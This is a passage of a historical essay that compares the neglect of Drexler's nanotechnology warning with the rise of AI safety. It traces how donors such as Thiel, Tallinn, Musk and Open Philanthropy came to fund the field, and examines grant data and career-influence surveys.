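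But the lack of progress may have been due to a lack of money. Drexler told Open Philanthropy that disagreement about feasibility was holding the technology back, and that it might arrive within a decade with enough investment and an agreed plan. Jones, who was also interviewed, thought progress was slow mainly because the science was hard. If Drexler was right, better funding could have produced the advances that would have made his warning credible. Jones's view gets some support from Snodin, who guesses that $10 million to $100 million a year goes to projects aimed fairly directly at the technology, though mostly by a route he considers unpromising.

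### The chemists' hostility and the early publicity

The Foresight Institute blames chemists who feared for their careers and grants. This account serves the institute's interests, but Smalley's concern about public support makes it plausible. Muehlhauser adds that Drexler's followers provoked some of the hostility. In his 2017 case studies, he compares them with advocates of cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them later. Both groups sought public attention before doing much technical work and disparaged scientists in the closest fields. Those scientists resented the attention and shut them out.

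The order of events fits this account only loosely. Drexler published a technical paper in 1981, five years before his popular book, but his detailed engineering analysis, *Nanosystems*, did not appear until 1992. Muehlhauser is also very unsure that any of this mattered, and says doubts about feasibility might entirely explain why both fields grew slowly.

AI safety gives further reason for doubt. It also began with popular writing, much of it on blogs, and most AI researchers ignored or dismissed it for years. It still grew, so early publicity and bad relations with nearby scientists cannot be enough to stop a field from forming. Both may still have done more damage in nanotechnology, where much of the research was paid for by one federal programme whose leaders opposed Drexler. AI safety researchers could seek support from private donors, universities and companies. They also won over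 senior AI researchers such as Russell and Bengio, whereas Joy was a computer designer with no standing among chemists.

### The donor that looked and the argument that weakened

No large donor ever adopted the cause. The Foresight Institute's revenue in 2013 was $814,135, and a sister organisation, the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, took in $2,194. The US government's 2015 budget provided more than $1.5 billion for nanotechnology in general.

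Open Philanthropy, a very large donor, published a review of the subject in June 2015, shortly before it made AI a priority. Nick Beckstead, who wrote it, had worked with Drexler at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, so Drexler's ideas got a sympathetic hearing. Beckstead's investigation was brief and drew mainly on conversations with five people. He found no scientific consensus on whether atomically precise manufacturing was feasible, and three of the five thought a dangerous version was further off than Drexler did. The interviewees thought an advance was extremely unlikely to surprise close observers unless it came from a secret government project. Beckstead concluded that the technology received little attention but "does not yet pose a significant risk".

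The lack of money therefore seems to be at least partly a result of the technology's slow progress. Open Philanthropy, which was willing to spend on unusual risks, examined this one and saw no urgency. It funded AI safety years before ChatGPT, but AI was already advancing quickly by then.

The review also found that there was little for new recruits to do. Drexler knew of no technical research agenda for making molecular manufacturing safe, whereas MIRI and the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, had proposed agendas for AI. He did suggest designing factories that could make only a limited range of products, and *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* analysed grey goo in technical terms, but neither led to a research programme that could employ many people.

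By then the argument had become less distinctive. Once Drexler had said that grey goo would require deliberate design, the remaining danger was that states or terrorists might misuse a powerful technology, and biology and nuclear physics pose the same danger. The central worry in AI safety is that a system might cause a catastrophe nobody intended, and its proponents never withdrew that claim. A defender of the ideas explanation can therefore say that the AI warning was the better one. That is fair, but it does not explain why so few people took up the nanotechnology warning between 1986 and 2004, when it still covered accidents.

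Even Snodin, who later argued for studying the subject, thought it needed little work. He gave a 20 to 70 per cent chance that advanced nanotechnology is possible at all, and only a 1 to 2 per cent chance that it would arrive by 2040 without a transformative advance in AI coming first. Because the effects could be enormous and almost nobody was studying them, he still wanted two or three people to be spending at least half their time on the subject within three years. He ranked it slightly below AI safety for someone equally suited to both. Effective altruist donors had plenty of money when he wrote, so the distance of the technology probably explains his modest request better than a shortage of funds does.

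### How much one comparison can prove

The nanotechnology case counts most clearly against the pure ideas explanation. Drexler and Joy were able people with a dramatic argument and a large audience, but they did not create a field. The case is less useful for choosing between money and capability, because Drexler's warning had neither a rich backer nor a fast-advancing technology, so its failure fits both explanations. Open Philanthropy's review somewhat favours capability, since the donor declined to act partly because the technology seemed distant. But by 2015 the warning was already 29 years old, and a rich backer in 1990 might have changed its course.

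The choice of case also matters. Muehlhauser picked his examples partly because they resembled AI safety as he saw it in 2016. Nanotechnology is interesting here because it started similarly but ended differently. Comparing many fields would reduce the risk of reading too much into one failure.

Nanotechnology may still provide a better test of the capability explanation. Snodin notes that AI is already helping scientists model molecules better, especially proteins, and might lead to surprisingly fast progress towards Drexler's machines. If assemblers began to look feasible and researchers then took up his warning before any large donor paid them to, that would support the capability explanation much more strongly than the warning's long neglect does.

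## How the first large donors came to fund AI safety, 2000–2016

Several rich donors acted on the warning about AI, though none did so for Drexler's warning about nanotechnology. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, began giving to MIRI in the winter of 2005–2006. Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype, followed in about 2009. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, made a much larger gift in 2015. Open Philanthropy, backed by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, agreed to its first AI safety funding the same year.

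Some supporters of the ideas explanation argue that the field's arguments persuaded these donors before they gave any money. If so, the early money was partly an effect of the ideas. The evidence that this happened is strong for Tallinn, mixed for Open Philanthropy and Musk, and weak for Thiel.

The table shows some of the main gifts. The figures come mostly from Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* and *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?*, Popular Science's profile of Tallinn.

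| Date | Donor | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005–2006 | Thiel | MIRI | Up to $100,000, matching other gifts |
| About 2009 | Tallinn | MIRI | $5,000 |
| 2010 | Thiel | MIRI | About $250,000 |
| 2010–2011 | Tallinn and Edwin Evans, an entrepreneur | MIRI | Up to $125,000, matching other gifts |
| 2012 | Tallinn | Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Cambridge | Nearly $200,000 |
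| 2014 | Jed McCaleb, a cryptocurrency developer | MIRI | $500,000 in cryptocurrency |
| 2015 | Musk | Future of Life Institute | $10 million |
| 2016 | Open Philanthropy | MIRI | $500,000 |

### MIRI's first decade

Yudkowsky was writing about superhuman AI before he had an institute or a salary. He published the first version of his essay "Staring into the Singularity" in 1996, when he was 17. In July 2000 he founded MIRI with Brian and Sabine Atkins. It was called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence until 2013. One of its first projects, cancelled in 2003, was a programming language meant to help people build a superhuman AI.

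Thiel made his first gift ten months after MIRI moved to the San Francisco Bay Area. He joined its board of advisers in February 2006, and that May MIRI held the first Singularity Summit, which became a yearly conference on the future of AI.

The best source on MIRI's finances is Karnofsky (2011), the notes of an interview with its staff. Holden Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and later led Open Philanthropy. The staff told him that MIRI spent about $500,000 a year and had raised between $500,000 and $700,000 in the past year. Thiel had therefore provided between 36 and 50 per cent of its income. Four full-time employees earned between $36,000 and $80,000, and Yudkowsky was the best paid. Several other people got room and board, and some of them also got $1,500 a month.

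Thiel may not have given because he feared AI. When he made his first gift, MIRI's official purpose was still to create a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", so someone who wanted AI sooner could have supported it. Karnofsky, who had watched Thiel speak at Singularity Summits, thought Thiel disagreed with MIRI. Thiel seemed to want faster innovation in general, whereas MIRI expected superhuman AI to be catastrophic by default. Karnofsky suspected Thiel was paying for the conference or for ambitious technology in general. This is an outsider's guess, but it makes the support of MIRI's largest early donor poor evidence that arguments about danger attracted the first money.

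More money might not have made the field grow much faster at this point. MIRI's staff told Karnofsky that they had no immediate plans for using more funding, although they thought that building a safe superhuman AI could one day cost several million dollars a year. Tallinn also thought that MIRI had enough for its current work. But MIRI might have made larger plans if it had expected larger gifts.

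### How Yudkowsky's writing persuaded Tallinn

Tallinn sold his shares in Skype after eBay bought the company in 2005. Two years later, while looking for something to do, he came across "Staring into the Singularity". He wrote a program to collect Yudkowsky's other writings, more than 1,000 articles and posts, and spent most of a year reading them. He then emailed Yudkowsky and met him at a café in California, where they talked for four hours. After that meeting he made his first donation, of $5,000, and by 2018 he had given MIRI more than $600,000.

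In an interview at Effective Altruism Global (2018), Tallinn said that the idea of recursive self-improvement had persuaded him most. The statistician I. J. Good had proposed it in 1965, and Tallinn came across it in Yudkowsky's blog posts. The argument is that designing AI takes intelligence, so an AI that was better at it than people could design a better AI or improve its own program. The new version would be even better at making improvements, so progress could speed up until people had no time to correct a mistake. Such a system could be dangerous without being hostile to anyone. Tallinn pointed out that humans have driven many species to extinction as a side effect of doing other things.

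Tallinn seems to have tested the argument before giving large sums. He compares judging arguments to debugging a program, where he looks for an error and takes a claim more seriously if he cannot find one. MIRI's staff told Karnofsky that Tallinn had spent several days in the Bay Area looking for anyone with a good rebuttal and found nobody. But the staff were describing one of their own donors, and a few days of conversations is not a thorough search.

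Tallinn met Yudkowsky and made his first donation about a year before DeepMind opened in 2010, and in May 2011 he told Karnofsky that MIRI had been the first group to bring the problem to his attention. *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity* (Kahn, 2020), a Fortune article about Tallinn, instead reports that investing in DeepMind first made both him and Musk worry about superhuman AI. That would mean seeing AI progress from the inside came first, which cannot be right for Tallinn given these dates.

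Tallinn is therefore the clearest example of a donor persuaded by ideas. He found the argument five years before AlexNet, nobody gave him a grant to read it, and he donated afterwards. His case shows that writing alone can win over a donor, but not that it often does, since "Staring into the Singularity" had been online for years and plenty of other rich people could have read it without reacting the same way.

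He may not have been the only one. According to Timelines, several of MIRI's larger donors first heard of it through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel that Yudkowsky began publishing free online in 2010.

### Karnofsky's long scepticism

Karnofsky's change of mind mattered more because it affected a much larger fortune. He described it in 2016 in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. He first heard about Yudkowsky's ideas in 2007, from people who later became part of effective altruism. He accepted that extremely powerful AI was possible in principle and that it might not share human values. But he felt unqualified to judge MIRI's work, and he gave the most weight to how few people with relevant expertise endorsed it. He assumed that AI experts had strong counterarguments and had not bothered to state them.

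By the February 2011 interview, he agreed that dangerous superhuman AI was an existential risk, but he doubted that MIRI had the right team or approach. When the staff mentioned Tallinn's support, he said that talking to Tallinn might push him towards changing his mind.

Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) published the resulting phone call and six weeks of emails. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, joined the call and was sceptical too. He thought MIRI's concepts were so vague that they probably would not apply to what actually happened. Karnofsky compared MIRI's research to trying to design Facebook before the internet was in use. Tallinn thought there was a double-digit percentage chance of an AI disaster that killed everyone, and said he had the attitude of someone with a terminal disease.

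Karnofsky and Tallinn eventually focused on whether a superhuman AI would act on its own. Karnofsky expected something like Google Maps, which suggests a route but doesn't drive the car. Tallinn answered that someone could easily connect such a system to a simple program that carried out its suggestions. He also thought Karnofsky's view depended on three things: the first superhuman AI would have to be of this safe kind, it would have to have no harmful side effects, and nobody could use it to build a more dangerous kind. He put the chance of all three at less than 10 per cent. Neither changed the other's mind. Karnofsky concluded that they disagreed mainly about philosophy and how people would behave, rather than about computer science.

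This exchange counts against the view that a good argument persuades anyone who examines it. Karnofsky was interested, accepted some of the premises and could talk with one of MIRI's best advocates, but he wasn't convinced. Tallinn's prediction has held up fairly well, though, since the AI agents that spread in 2025 are largely question-answering systems that developers have connected to tools for taking actions.

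Karnofsky, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a long post from May 2012, explained why GiveWell would not recommend MIRI. He made three main objections:

- Even if MIRI built an AI whose goals it believed it had proved safe, and 100 brilliant people had checked the proof, he gave a catastrophe a chance of more than 90 per cent. One undetected mistake would be enough.
- MIRI ignored the difference between tools and agents. Both work out which action would best achieve some aim, but a tool then displays the result to a person, whereas an agent carries out the action. Karnofsky thought that tools were much safer and that almost all existing software worked this way.
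- MIRI's scenario required a sudden jump to superhuman AI. He thought it more likely that less powerful AI would change the world first and make MIRI's theories irrelevant.

He also criticised MIRI as an organisation. Thieves had taken $118,803 from it in 2009, more than a fifth of that year's budget. He complained again that it had few impressive endorsements, and wrote that clear statements of support from Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil would shift his views somewhat. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, replied that the complaints were generally either correct or ones MIRI had not yet answered clearly in writing.

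Karnofsky was rejecting MIRI more than the whole subject. In the same post, he called reducing the risk of human extinction a fairly promising area for philanthropy and said he planned to investigate it.

### What changed between 2012 and 2015

In 2013 Karnofsky moved to San Francisco, where he met more people who worked in AI. They gave him the impression that most of their colleagues weren't interested in the dangers MIRI discussed, or feared looking unserious if they talked about them. They did not seem to have the strong counterarguments he had imagined. He was still critical of MIRI itself, and in October 2013 he met its staff to discuss what he saw as a bad strategy (transcript in Open Philanthropy, *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, 2013).

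Karnofsky's opinion of MIRI's reasoning improved after another discussion with Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky in January 2014 (Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky, 2014). He had met many MIRI supporters who argued that the high stakes justified donations even if the chance of success was tiny. He came to see that MIRI's key staff did not rely on this argument, and usually tried to show that the important scenarios had a probability of at least 1 or 10 per cent.

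Karnofsky gives most weight to the events that began in mid-2014, when Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, published *Superintelligence*, a book about the dangers of AI far beyond human ability. It became a New York Times best-seller, according to The New Yorker's *The Doomsday Invention* (2015). Karnofsky had skimmed the book before publication and thought its message was "very similar" to MIRI's, though clearer and more careful. He expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it.

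Instead, the book received a lot of praise, including from public figures. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, agreed that giving AI systems the right values was a real problem. Karnofsky read the criticisms that did appear and found none compelling. None of the AI researchers whose responses he saw used his distinction between tools and agents, so he began to doubt that it explained their earlier lack of interest. Friends in the field also told him that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues.

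The second major event was a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015, organised by the Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit. Open Philanthropy had paused its investigation of AI risk until the conference, and planned to send representatives. An open letter followed. Karnofsky recognised that it was worded too broadly to count as an endorsement of Bostrom's arguments, but reports from the meeting convinced him that AI researchers were not hiding a decisive objection. Nate Soares, who became MIRI's director later that year, called the conference the turning point when top academics began to focus on AI risk.

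Karnofsky ranks advances in AI below these two events. He had learned more about deep learning and about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. Reinforcement learning seemed to make agents easier to build than tools, and both methods produced systems whose workings people struggled to understand. This undermined his 2012 objection.

### Did he change his mind because of the argument?

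Karnofsky has said that Bostrom's book mattered to him mainly because of how people responded to it. He had already known its central argument for seven years. A critic could conclude that he followed fashion, and that the field's success with donors depended on famous supporters rather than good reasoning.

Karnofsky had reason to give up his theory that AI researchers had strong counterarguments but had not voiced them. If the theory were right, a best-selling book on the subject should have brought those counterarguments out, but they did not appear. People who cannot check a technical argument themselves often have to reason like this.

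But the test was weaker than it looks, because researchers who thought the subject silly might have ignored a philosopher's book just as they had ignored MIRI. Praise from public figures is little evidence of whether experts have good objections. The people who went to Puerto Rico were probably also more open to the subject than AI researchers in general.

Some of the support came from people with close ties to MIRI. Bostrom advised MIRI, which had helped with his book. Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute. Another co-founder, the physicist Max Tegmark, had become interested partly through MIRI's Singularity Summits, according to an assessment quoted in Timelines. So Karnofsky was not seeing many separate groups reach the same conclusion, although Russell's agreement still mattered because of his standing in AI. Even Russell's interest was not new, since the 2009 edition of his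 textbook with Peter Norvig had cited Yudkowsky.

AI progress may also have mattered more than Karnofsky's ranking suggests. MIRI had made similar arguments for years with little success, and Bostrom's book succeeded after deep learning had begun to produce striking results. Bostrom's clearer writing and his position at Oxford could explain the difference, but so could the fact that powerful AI seemed more plausible by 2014. If that was the reason, AI progress would have influenced Karnofsky both directly and through the people whose reactions he was watching.

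### Tallinn's reputation and Huw Price

The philosopher Huw Price also changed his mind after seeing who took the argument seriously, as he described in *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen* (Price 2013). In the summer of 2011 he shared a taxi in Copenhagen with Tallinn, who thought he was as likely to die in an accident involving AI as from heart disease or cancer. Price, who was about to take up a chair at Cambridge, introduced Tallinn to the astronomer Martin Rees, and the three of them set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk there.

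In 2018 Tallinn cited Price as an example of how he could lend his reputation to other people's arguments. He said Price had explicitly written that he began to take these risks seriously because someone with a practical reputation in software did. Price's own essay is less definite. He had already heard that AI might be dangerous, but had never met anyone who found the danger so pressing, let alone someone "with their feet so firmly on the ground in the software business". He was impressed that Tallinn was trying to do something about it.

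Price then made his own case, arguing that human intelligence is the product of biological limits, such as the size of the birth canal and the energy a body can spare. It has been almost constant for thousands of years and explains our success as a species. Machines may escape those limits, and Price saw no good reason to be confident that humans would come through such a change safely. He also thought Tallinn had been too pessimistic in the taxi. So he didn't simply defer to Tallinn, although meeting him seems to have made Price give the argument more attention.

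Tallinn was known for Skype, not for AI research. Price wrote that colleagues at Cambridge queued to shake Tallinn's hand and thank him for keeping them in touch with distant grandchildren. His business success gave him access to people who might have ignored Yudkowsky, whether or not Tallinn gave them money. The money explanation usually covers only what donors pay for, so it leaves out this influence.

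### Musk's gift and Open Philanthropy's first grants

Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute in 2015, about 20 times MIRI's annual spending in 2011. His reasons are harder to trace than Tallinn's. Kahn attributes Musk's first worries to his investment in DeepMind and says Bostrom's views also influenced him. Kahn got the order of events wrong for Tallinn, so his account of Musk needs other support, but it is plausible that both seeing a leading AI company from the inside and reading about the dangers played a part.

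The gift and the other new attention first made Karnofsky wonder whether the field still needed Open Philanthropy, which looked for causes that other donors neglected. He worried that whatever had convinced him had also convinced everyone else. During 2015, Open Philanthropy examined the Future of Life Institute's plan to fund research, decided to contribute, and paid the researcher Daniel Dewey to survey the field.

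During the same year Karnofsky significantly changed his mind about how soon AI might transform society. In early 2016 he argued that there was more than a 10 per cent chance that it would do so by 2036. Open Philanthropy's *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff*, a guide to its publications, lists this argument among its reasons for funding the area. This complicates the claim that arguments about danger came before the money. By early 2015 Karnofsky already believed the risk was real but wasn't yet sure it was a good cause for Open Philanthropy. His forecast about AI progress changed after that, before he decided to make the cause a priority.

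Open Philanthropy made its first grant to MIRI, of $500,000, in August 2016, nine years after Karnofsky had heard of MIRI. It did so despite "strong reservations" about the research it had reviewed. It had come to believe that MIRI was working on a real problem, but was not necessarily convinced by MIRI's solution. From 2017, it made much larger grants to several organisations.

The role of Moskovitz and Tuna is much less clear. Karnofsky (2016), in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, wrote that his change of mind had been "a major factor" in the decision to work on AI risk at Open Philanthropy, which had deliberately given the views of individual leaders and staff a lot of weight. He did not describe what the couple thought about AI, so his account shows only that ideas and events persuaded their adviser. It also implies that the field's largest source of money depended heavily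 on his judgement, and that someone else in his job might have decided differently.

### How far to trust the donors' accounts

Donors have reasons to remember themselves as having followed the evidence. Tallinn's retelling of what Price wrote suggests how a story can become neater in ways that favour the teller. Karnofsky also needed his 2016 account to explain why Open Philanthropy was starting to fund effective altruist organisations that he had previously doubted.

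Much of Karnofsky's story can be compared with what he wrote at the time. In 2011 and 2012 he said that impressive endorsements would influence him, and in 2014 and 2015 they did, which makes it less likely that he invented the explanation afterwards. The records also make the reversal look more gradual. He had accepted by February 2011 that AI could be an existential risk. In June 2014, shortly before Bostrom's book came out, he wrote that his best guess was that people were neglecting a real problem, and that he hoped to make it a priority if he was right. The book and the conference may have confirmed a view he was already forming.

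Karnofsky admits that his social circle had some influence on him but calls it relatively minor. He shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who had worked at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, and he is not the best judge of how much such ties affected him. But personal ties were not enough to secure funding from Open Philanthropy, since Beckstead had also worked with Drexler and still saw no urgency in nanotechnology.

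### What the money did

Even if arguments persuaded every donor, the field may still have needed their money to grow. Tallinn came across the idea of recursive self-improvement in blog posts that Yudkowsky wrote while working for MIRI, which Thiel was helping to fund. Thiel may not have shared MIRI's fears, but his money helped support the writer who persuaded the next major donor. Yudkowsky might have written the posts anyway, since he had started writing about superhuman AI before anyone paid him. It is less likely that he would have had an institute with staff and a yearly conference without donors.

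Donors also helped make possible the events that influenced Karnofsky. The Future of Life Institute and MIRI both relied on donations, so earlier and much smaller gifts helped create the attention that brought in Open Philanthropy.

By 2016 Karnofsky thought one of the best things a philanthropist could do was support people who shared the philanthropist's values and help their communities grow, rather than expect good arguments to spread by themselves. He cited the conservative legal movement as an example. Beckstead began looking for ways to do the same for effective altruism.

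## What philanthropy built before ChatGPT, 2016–2022

Open Philanthropy's plan for AI safety was mostly to recruit people. Daniel Dewey, who had surveyed the field for it in 2015, was running its AI programme in 2017. In *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, Dewey (2017) expected AI to change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution. He thought this would go better if capable people had already spent years studying the dangers and criticising each other's work. Open Philanthropy could measure whether the field was growing, but it could not test which grants made a catastrophe less likely.

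A new academic field needs professors to supervise students, students who want to work on its problems, and workshops where they can meet. Each is hard to get without the others, so Open Philanthropy paid for all of them. Its biggest academic grants at that point went to Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley and to Yoshua Bengio's institute in Montreal. It also held a workshop for academics and planned a fellowship for PhD students. Dewey said AI researchers had been easier to interest than he expected.

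Building a field in policy was harder, because no university discipline already had people with the right mix of knowledge. Dewey admitted that Open Philanthropy was "not really sure how to build this field". It later supported the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington, and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which began in Oxford. Open Philanthropy defined the problem broadly enough to interest people who had no opinion about superhuman AI. Its *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* gives the example of a limited AI system that automates part of nuclear command and helps start a war by accident.

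### Where the money went

*Open Philanthropy's AI grants*, an analysis of 107 grants, finds that the yearly total rose by about $9 million a year between 2015 and 2021, from about $3 million to $59 million on a fitted line, in 2020 prices. Actual spending was much more uneven, since one large multi-year grant could dominate the total for the year in which Open Philanthropy awarded it. In 2022 its AI grants came to about $72 million. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* (22tom, 2024) finds that Open Philanthropy's funding for technical research peaked in 2022. By late October 2024, it had made $28 million of technical grants for 2024.

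The table shows some of the main grants. The figures come mostly from Open Philanthropy's own records, including *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) and *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)*.

| Year | Recipient | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Future of Life Institute | Research grants | $1.2 million |
| 2017 | OpenAI | General support and a partnership | $30 million |
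| 2019–2022 | PhD students | Four yearly classes of fellows | $7.5 million |
| 2021 | CHAI | Five years of support | $11 million |
| 2022 | Various researchers | Safety projects on deep learning systems | $14.5 million |
| 2022 | Massachusetts Institute of Technology | Research on AI trends and their effects | $13.3 million |
| 2022 | Redwood Research | General support | $10.7 million |
| 2022 | Center for AI Safety | General support | $5.2 million |
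| 2022 | MATS | Training new safety researchers | $5.1 million |
| 2022 | Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank | AI policy | $4.8 million |

These totals leave out a second Open Philanthropy budget, for growing the part of effective altruism concerned with the long-term future, which also came to about $72 million in 2022. It paid for shared offices near Harvard, marketing for 80,000 Hours, and fellowships for students who ran university groups. Many of the people it reached never worked on AI, but some did, so the AI budget alone understates what Open Philanthropy spent on the field's growth.

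### A few donors

Most of this money came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. A critic replying to a post by an Open Philanthropy staff member said that Good Ventures in those years almost never turned down a grant that Open Philanthropy recommended. Dewey had expected other funders to arrive after 2016, when AI was attracting more attention, but he saw few.

Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund began making grants in 2019. The Long-Term Future Fund made smaller grants, often to individuals, but roughly half its money came from Open Philanthropy, so counting funds overstates the number of independent donors. In 2021 people who had grown rich from cryptocurrency gave MIRI nearly $20 million, and the Future of Life Institute received cryptocurrency worth about $665 million. The gift to the institute was larger than everything Open Philanthropy had spent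 on AI, though the institute could not spend it all at once. FTX's founders became large donors in 2022.

### What would have existed anyway

Some of the work would probably have gone ahead without Open Philanthropy. Russell took the dangers of AI seriously before Open Philanthropy funded him, and as a professor he could choose his own research. But he would have found it harder to pay for a centre with several other professors and their students.

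Bengio's case gives less support to the money explanation. His institute received its grant in 2017, but he says he changed his priorities only after ChatGPT appeared. The grant may have had more effect on his students, whom Dewey hoped to involve.

OpenAI had other rich backers, so the $30 million may have mattered less than the influence that came with it. Dewey described the grant as an active partnership that would combine the two organisations' talents and resources.

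The independent research groups of 2021 and 2022 are the strongest evidence for the money explanation. Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety had no commercial product to support them. Without donors, some of their staff might have done similar work at universities or AI companies, but the field would have had fewer organisations independent of those companies.

Later events make it seem less likely that another donor would have replaced Moskovitz and Tuna, even as AI improved. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 guide to the field's donors, finds that the big funders, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, had long been involved. AI's prominence after ChatGPT had not brought in much money from newly converted donors. Some rich people may have stayed away because Open Philanthropy was already there, so this is only moderate evidence that nobody would have taken its place.

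### What people said had influenced their careers

In late 2020 Open Philanthropy surveyed people working on or interested in AI safety, pandemic prevention and related causes. It asked advisers to suggest people with promising careers, invited 242 of them and offered each $200. The survey took two to three hours, and 217 people completed it.

In its main question, Open Philanthropy asked respondents what had increased their "expected positive impact" beyond the "default outcome" for people of similar ability and background. They could mention anything since their teenage years, then chose the four factors that mattered most. Slightly under half of the 867 answers were clearly connected to effective altruism or similar communities. The others ranged from medical school to supportive families.

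Another part of the survey listed 34 organisations, writings and meeting places and asked how much each had helped or hindered. Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* reports that organisations received 60 to 70 per cent of the credit, writings 20 to 30 per cent, and discussion groups and forums most of the rest. When conversations with particular people were included, the answers to the open question gave organisations about 40 per cent of the credit, individuals 30 per cent, writings 15 per cent and groups and forums 10 per cent.

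80,000 Hours and university groups did well on several measures, as did the writings of Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Peter Singer. Rose notes that some authors' work seemed to matter as much as whole organisations.

Open Philanthropy ran a similar survey in 2023. *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, by Asya, reports that 60 per cent of respondents, when naming their four main influences, included at least one programme or organisation that Asya's team was funding. The table gives some of the answers from 329 people.

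| Influence | Share who named it |
|---|---|
| University groups | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 12% |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 11% |
| The philosopher William MacAskill's writing | 5% |
| Singer's writing | 4% |
| Bostrom's writing | 4% |
| Redwood Research's training courses | 2% |
| MATS | 2% |

These results support both the money explanation and the ideas explanation. Donors paid for the groups and conferences where people discussed the field's arguments. A student who joined a reading group and then changed careers may have needed both the arguments and somebody to organise the group.

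### Problems with a funder's survey

Respondents to the 2020 survey had some reason to praise Open Philanthropy's projects, because it could see who had given each answer and many of them worked in fields where it was the largest donor. Open Philanthropy tried to encourage criticism, and advised readers to mostly ignore its own high ranking. But some of the advisers who chose the respondents also worked for organisations in the survey.

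Some rankings gave more weight to people whose careers Open Philanthropy and its advisers thought more valuable. This favored OpenAI in those rankings, because its employees tended to have high weights and to credit their employer. Rose also points out that the survey mostly recorded success stories. It could not show how many people attended the same events and lost interest, or might have joined if the community had been different.

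The 60 per cent figure could also be high even if each programme made little difference, because when a donor funds most of the programmes in a field, most people in the field will have attended one. People answering the 2020 question about influences were also told not to worry yet about whether something else would have had the same effect. The money mainly saved time for one grantmaker whom Asya quotes, who received a career grant and attended a GovAI fellowship but says, "I probably would've eventually found my way into AI governance work regardless."

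Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* gives some support to Open Philanthropy's findings and had about ten times as many respondents. In it, 39 per cent named personal contacts as one of the largest influences on their ability to do good, and 37 per cent named the 80,000 Hours website. 80,000 Hours is therefore unlikely to have seemed important only because its donor was asking the questions. But this survey covered effective altruists in general, most of whom did not work on AI safety.

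None of these surveys is a good test of the training programmes. Only six people named MATS in 2023, when it was still new. Measuring what such a programme adds would require comparing people it narrowly accepted with people it narrowly rejected, to see how many in each group were working on AI safety a few years later.

### Did GPT-2 and GPT-3 bring people in?

In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2, a weaker predecessor of the language model GPT-3. Both models may have led people to join the field without any help from donors. But they came too late to explain how most respondents to the 2020 survey became interested, since respondents had on average first heard of effective altruism or related ideas in 2015. Rose thinks most of the influences recorded in the survey date from 2015 to 2018.

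Effective altruists also began to rate AI risk more highly before GPT-2, according to the cause rankings in the *EA Survey 2020*. Individuals may not have changed their minds, since the average rating would also have risen if people who cared more about poverty left and people who cared more about AI joined.

The 2020 survey came too early to include people who joined in 2021 and 2022, when the number of new technical organisations surged. It also reached fewer of those who had joined shortly before it, because Open Philanthropy's advisers had had less time to get to know them. The 2023 survey is more relevant. Its published list of common influences includes no AI systems, but it also omits partners and natural curiosity, which some respondents named. Asya's list covers mostly organisations and writings, so it may have left out AI systems too.

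The wording of the 2020 question also made people less likely to mention GPT-3. Open Philanthropy asked what set them apart from their peers, who had seen GPT-3 too. An advance that made everybody somewhat more worried could have helped the field grow without seeming to explain any particular career. Open Philanthropy wanted to know which programmes to fund, so it had little reason to ask about such an effect.

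Asya also published eight career stories, and AI progress clearly plays a role in only one of them. Adam joined a reading group at Harvard, made friends there and became more convinced that the problem was urgent as language models improved. He then trained through MATS and went to work at Redwood Research. Asya chose people who seemed to be doing valuable work, so the stories are not representative.

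AI progress also changed what philanthropists funded. In 2016 Open Philanthropy supported MIRI's theoretical research despite its doubts. By 2022 it was paying for experiments on deep learning systems, studies of the inner workings of language models, and a computing cluster for safety researchers. Without GPT-3 or something like it, a donor with the same budget would have had fewer useful experiments to fund.

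### How MATS began

MATS pairs trainees with experienced safety researchers. Full-time students at Stanford started it in 2021, before Open Philanthropy gave about $1 million towards it in April 2022 and a further $4 million that October and November. The students may have had earlier funding for their pilot, however.

Ryan Kidd, who has co-led MATS since late 2022, joined the pilot as a trainee. He read Yudkowsky's fiction and the rationalist forum LessWrong at school, but did not expect human-level AI soon until he came across the idea again through effective altruism in about 2020. During a physics PhD he helped run a university effective altruism group, and his interests moved from climate change to nuclear winter, then to AI after he read *The Precipice*, a book about existential risk by the philosopher Toby Ord. Asya's summary of his career mentions no AI result, but GPT-3 came out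 in 2020 and may have made the idea of human-level AI arriving soon more believable.

Two research institutes then rejected Kidd. He joined the MATS pilot, went to a workshop on AI risk in Berkeley, and sent one of the organisers a document on how to improve MATS. They invited him to help run it. His case is not evidence about the students who founded MATS, but his own interest in the field came before the job, and the programme gave him a way in.

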